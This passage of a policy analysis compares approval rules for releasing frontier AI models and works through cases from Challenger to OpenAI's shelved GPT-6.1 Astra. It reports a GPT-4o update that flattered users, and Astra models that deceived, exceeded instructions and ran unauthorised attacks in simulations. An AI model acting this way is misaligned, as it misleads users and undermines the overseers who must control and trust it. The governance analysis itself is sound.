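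The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, is more demanding about the decision to go ahead. A developer that signs it may do so only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. It must also divide responsibility for owning risks, overseeing them and checking that the process works, so that the same people don't do all three. The developer sends a report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release, but doesn't need the office's approval. The European Commission can act later, including by making a developer restrict or withdraw a model. This is a veto after deployment, like the OpenAI board's.

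The US government went further in June 2026, when it decided which customers could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ordered restrictions that took two Anthropic models offline. People disagree about whether such an arrangement amounts to licensing. A developer that gets no answer must wait if it needs a licence, but may release its model if the review is voluntary. However, if the government can block a model after release, a cautious developer may wait for explicit approval even though no rule requires it. The government then has a veto in practice, without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that usually come with a licensing law.

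OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Anthropic goes further and says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. A body that rules on adequacy could refuse a deployment, while an evaluator only provides evidence. Either might reduce the errors that a developer's own staff share, but an outside body with a veto would also add wrongful refusals, especially if it lacked the staff to review quickly.

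The EU AI Act has an explicit two-person rule, which applies to decisions made with an AI system, not to the decision to deploy one. When a remote biometric identification system matches a person's face to a record, for example, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can exempt policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

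The word "separately" matters because separate checks prevent one person from copying the other. However, both may still trust the machine's match or struggle with the same blurred photograph.

### The structures compared

The table gives the rules as written. For the three developers marked 2025, it describes the texts from that year.

| Structure | Who must agree | Who can block | Order | What the deciders see | Who appoints them |
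| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report: unanimity of two | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently either one | Staff draft and criticise; the two approve; board and Trust learn afterwards | The report and feedback on it | Board appoints the CEO; not stated for the officer |
| Anthropic, marginal risk: unanimity of four | The same two, the board and the Trust | Any of the four | Order of the four approvals not stated | The report and feedback on it | Trust can choose a majority of the board; trustees choose their successors |
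| OpenAI: one decider with an adviser | CEO or designee | CEO or designee; the board can reverse | Advisory group recommends; CEO decides; board may review | Group sees reports on capabilities and safeguards; CEO gets its recommendation and reasons | CEO or designee appoints the group |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: internal approval | A corporate governance body | That body | After staff prepare a safety case | The safety case | Not stated |
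| Microsoft, 2025: executives with advisers | Responsible executives or delegates | The same executives | After staff make a recommendation | Test results and the recommendation | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025: executives with advisers | A leadership team | The same team | After specialists assess the remaining risk | The specialists' analysis | Not stated |
| EU code of practice: self-approval with later veto | The developer | The Commission, afterwards | Developer decides and reports to the AI Office | AI Office sees the model report | Developer chooses its own reviewers |
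| California SB 53: self-approval with disclosure | The developer | No state body before release | Developer decides and publishes | The public sees the framework and report | Developer chooses its own reviewers |
| US government, June 2026: veto in practice | Developer and administration | Administration | Before or after release | Unclear | Elected and appointed officials |
| EU biometric check: unanimity of two | At least two people | Either one | Separately | The match; other material not specified | The organisation using the system |

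### What the rules leave out

Writers on AI governance raised many of these design questions before most of the current frameworks existed. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, discusses what such a board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should decide, whether its decisions should bind the company and what resources it needs. The developers' texts now cover responsibility and binding force fairly well, but they cover voting in much less detail.

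Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies a voting rule for the groups in its approval structure. Anthropic's policy requires the approval of the board and the Trust without saying whether a bare majority of each is enough. OpenAI's chair can settle the advisory group's position alone. A recommendation that leaves out how the reviewers split hides information that the next decision-maker could use. If five independent reviewers with the running example's error rates all approve a system, their votes raise the odds that it is safe by a factor of about 1,800. If they split three to two in favor, the factor is 1.4. The CEO could receive the same recommendation to deploy in both cases.

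The companies keep some record of disagreement. Anthropic sends internal criticisms to its board along with the final report, and shows the full report to at least 200 employees. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation. But neither company promises to publish a dissent by one of its own approvers or advisers, or to announce when its CEO rejects a recommendation to refuse approval. Without these disclosures, outsiders can't tell whether an advisory group influences decisions or mostly agrees with them.

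The developers may have good reasons for keeping dissents private. Reviewers might speak less freely if every doubt became public, and a detailed objection could show attackers where the safeguards are weak. A company could address both concerns by publishing only the vote count and the number of recommendations that executives overrode each year.

The two frameworks also do not limit how often staff can resubmit a refused system. Repeated reviews are part of OpenAI's process, since the group can ask for better safeguards and then look again. Another review is sensible when the safeguards have improved, but a refused system is much more likely to be unsafe than a new candidate. A rule could therefore require staff to list what has changed since the refusal, and require reviewers to apply a stricter standard if very little has changed.

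The approval rules can also change between decisions, and at both Anthropic and OpenAI the people who must follow them have a leading part in rewriting them. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some gave outsiders more power, such as the Trust's say over external reviewers, but the July version reduced the number of employees entitled to see the full report. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and the CEO decides, as with deployments.

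## Cases: approvals that failed and approvals that were withheld

A written rule sets out who should decide, but not whether anyone consulted those reviewers or what they knew at the time. Case reports can supply some of this information. But nobody can rerun a decision under a different rule, so any claim about what would have happened under one is an inference.

### Challenger: an objection that stopped halfway up

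NASA approved space shuttle launches through a hierarchy of readiness reviews in which every level had to approve. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's centres then reviewed the parts they were responsible for. The next review was by the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and the final one was by a conference chaired by the head of space flight, Jesse Moore. In the last 48 hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over and dealt with new problems.

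Challenger passed every level of launch review in January 1986. O-rings sealed the joints in its booster rockets. Since 1982, NASA had listed these seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a 1985 flight came back with damaged O-rings, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, placed a formal constraint on later launches. He then waived it six times in a row.

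The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. Several inches of readiness paperwork for the flight didn't mention the O-ring problem. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the commission concluded that those at the top level never learned how serious the concern was.

All six flights under a waiver returned safely, but this was weak evidence that the joint was safe. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, all six would return safely 53 percent of the time.

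On 27 January, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). At a 2 p.m. meeting, the management team discussed how the cold would affect the launch pad's water systems, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. The team asked its members to call if any problem arose, so from then on silence counted as approval.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, objected that afternoon because the forecast was far below any temperature they had data for. In a teleconference at 5:45 p.m., the company said that in its opinion NASA should delay the launch. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at Marshall, took this as advice to delay and recommended alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Reinartz told Marshall's director about the concerns, but testified that he himself decided not to take them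 to Aldrich's level.

A second teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol advised in writing against launching below 53°F. It then left the line to confer privately, and its managers reversed the recommendation while its engineers kept objecting. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had asked earlier that day for this to be an engineering decision rather than a management one. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard.

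According to the commission, the people who made the final decision did not know about the written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition, and would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. If that is right, another level of approval would have added little. Four independent levels with the running example's error rates would approve 0.16 percent of unsafe launches. If the top two levels see paperwork that shows no problems, and so approve an unsafe launch as readily as a safe one, the four levels would approve 3.2 percent, 20 times as many.

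A rule that sent every written objection from a contractor straight to Moore would plausibly have stopped the launch. A veto for Thiokol's engineers would plausibly have stopped it too, if nobody else could withdraw the veto. NASA already had one formal block, the launch constraint, and it failed because the manager responsible for the boosters could lift it without telling his superiors.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a book about the decision that the sociologist Diane Vaughan published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster. Her best-known idea is the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept a warning sign because nothing bad has followed it so far. The commission likewise found that NASA and Thiokol came to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk. On this view, better communication might have helped less than the commission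 thought, since Moore would have heard about the O-rings from managers who sincerely believed the damage was tolerable.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update: a doubt that was outweighed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This time the people who approved the update knew about the misgivings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

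OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem.

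OpenAI then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". It has not disclosed who made the decision or whether anybody voted. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The favourable evidence was probably less independent than it looked. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well in it. The testers judged the model by a different standard, so even a vague doubt from them was more informative than another good score.

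Giving the expert testers a veto would plausibly have stopped the launch, but it would also block some good updates. How many depends on the number of testers with a veto and the number who must object. Suppose ten testers each feel uneasy about 10 percent of good updates, independently of one another. If one objection is enough to block an update, 65 percent of good updates fail, compared with 7 percent if three are required. A less drastic rule would let a single objection delay the launch until somebody had designed a test for the suspected problem. Here, that might have meant waiting a few days for a test of sycophancy.

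OpenAI changed its process in a similar direction. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. Testers' doubts now count for more, but they still don't amount to a veto, because the announcement doesn't specify how many testers must object or who weighs their objections against the quantitative results.

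### The India test: a review that may not have happened

An approval structure cannot stop a deployment that is never submitted to it. In 2023 Microsoft told the British government that it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, with processes dating from 2021. Models that reached certain capability thresholds were to go to this board before their first release, and Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of its own products.

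Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he was told that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The New York Times published his account in June 2024. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users and, by his account, did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

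Microsoft disputed this. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said the company first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms but did not address the India tests in the statements quoted in the article.

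Some kind of test clearly took place. Fortune (2023) found a post from November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum, in which a user in India shared replies from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing that it had tested its chatbot in India. These reports do not establish which model the chatbot used.

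More testimony came in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. The model posed no major risk, but Campbell thought it important to set a precedent of following safety processes reliably. If that is accurate, the deployment broke procedure but released nothing unsafe, so the approval structure failed without producing a wrongful approval.

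In the same case, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, described another possible bypass. She testified that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about the company's change of structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether either bypass happened.

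If Kokotajlo's account is right, changing the board's voting rule would have made no difference, because the board did not vote before the test began. Bypasses weaken strict rules the most. If 5 percent of unsafe systems never go before a unanimous panel of three, the share that gets through in the running example rises from 0.8 to 5.8 percent. With the same bypass rate, the share for a two-of-three panel rises from 10.4 to 14.9 percent.

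A technical lock would plausibly have worked better than a stricter vote. OpenAI could have withheld the files needed to run a new model until the board had recorded its approval. The companies would also have needed to agree that a test on ordinary users counts as a deployment, since a product team in a hurry has an incentive to think it doesn't.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal by the developer

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and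 OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Jain explained the decision, but the news reports don't identify who made it. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the CEO decides, mainly covers other hazards, so a refusal over deception may have gone through a different process. The refusal is consistent with OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophantic update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but we can only guess whether that promise influenced the decision.

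It is also unclear whether the refusal was right. OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, after delaying parts of its development to strengthen the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute then found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard between the two decisions. If neither is true, one of the decisions was probably a mistake.

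The main public objection was that a private company made the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the refusal but calls it negligent and naive to rely on any private company for such decisions. A developer gains from having the best model on the market, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic over the delay. Competitors may also be less careful than OpenAI was. Jackson adds that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and was slow to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

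Some incentives favor holding a model back. Jackson notes signs that investors react badly to talk about unsafe models, which counts against the theory that OpenAI withheld this one as publicity. A month earlier, when OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman also said that the length and quality of such pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

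A stricter rule would have led to the same refusal, so the case for an outside veto rests on decisions where the developer wants to go ahead. Suppose commercial pressure leads a developer to approve 60 percent of unsafe systems and 98 percent of safe ones. If an independent outside reviewer with the running example's error rates could veto the developer's approvals, 12 percent of unsafe systems and 88 percent of safe ones would be approved. The outside reviewer alone would approve 20 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones. Even a badly biased developer's refusals are therefore worth keeping, so it is better to add a government veto to the company's review than to replace that review.

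### June 2026: a veto from outside

The US government had used something close to such a veto three months earlier. The Commerce Department issued a directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release, and the government intervened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its launch.

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model to a few partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

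The government had seen a preview of the model's abilities. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, and that they wanted to be sure the company had adequate safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it. Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, and hoped for a release a couple of weeks later.

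This was formally a request, but it came in the same month as the directive to Anthropic, so OpenAI could reasonably have expected a similar directive if it refused. That fear can't fully explain why OpenAI agreed, however, because OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

The outside veto probably changed the outcome. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 did not cross its own risk threshold, and Altman's memo suggests that he would have preferred a different kind of release. No published evidence settles whether the model was safe enough for the public. If it was, the intervention caused a partial wrongful refusal that lasted as long as the delay. If it wasn't, the government prevented a wrongful approval that OpenAI's own process would have allowed.

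Lutnick's condition resembles a unanimity rule with no fixed list of members. Under such a rule, five independent agencies with the running example's error rates would approve only 59 percent of safe systems. Agencies named on a published list, each responsible for a particular hazard, would plausibly have reached the same decision about GPT-5.6 with less risk of blocking safe models later.

Approving customers one at a time also creates many small decisions. Suppose two of the applicants would misuse the model, and officials wrongly accept one in five such applicants. The chance that at least one of the two gets access is then 36 percent. That is much lower than with a public release, which both could use, but the risk grows with every batch of new applicants.

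### Which decisions become known

All five cases are public because they were newsworthy, so they are a poor sample of approval decisions. A sound approval doesn't lead to a presidential commission, as a launch that kills seven people does. Refusals become known mainly when outsiders already expected the product, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company drops a model it never announced, outsiders may never learn of the decision.

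The running example illustrates how misleading the public record could be. A two-of-three panel that reviews 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe, makes about 10 wrongful approvals, 25 wrongful refusals and 875 correct approvals. Suppose the press reports half of the wrongful approvals, one in 200 correct approvals and one in 100 wrongful refusals. More than half of the approvals in the news would be wrongful, although only 1.2 percent of all approvals were. The press would report a wrongful refusal about once every 4,000 reviews.

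This bias makes strict rules look better than they are. If the same panel switched to unanimity, the number of failures in the news would fall by a factor of 13. Wrongful refusals would rise from 25 to 244 per 1,000 systems, but the press would report only two or three of them. Someone who relied on case reports would conclude that unanimity prevents disasters and causes almost no wrongful refusals.

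Warnings have the same problem. After a failure, investigators look for people who had doubts and usually find some. Suppose testers feel uneasy before 10 percent of good updates and 50 percent of bad ones, and one update in ten is bad. Nearly two thirds of the updates that made them uneasy would be good, but those doubts would usually go unreported because no failure followed.

The accounts also come from people with a stake in them. OpenAI wrote the account of its own sycophantic update, and the evidence about the India test comes from a company defending itself, a critic who had left OpenAI, and testimony in a lawsuit. The Rogers Commission could question witnesses and check their testimony against documents, yet Reinartz and Lovingood still disagreed about whether Thiokol had recommended a delay during the first call.

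Developers could make cases more informative by recording every reviewer's doubts before each decision and later publishing how many of those doubts preceded launches that went well.
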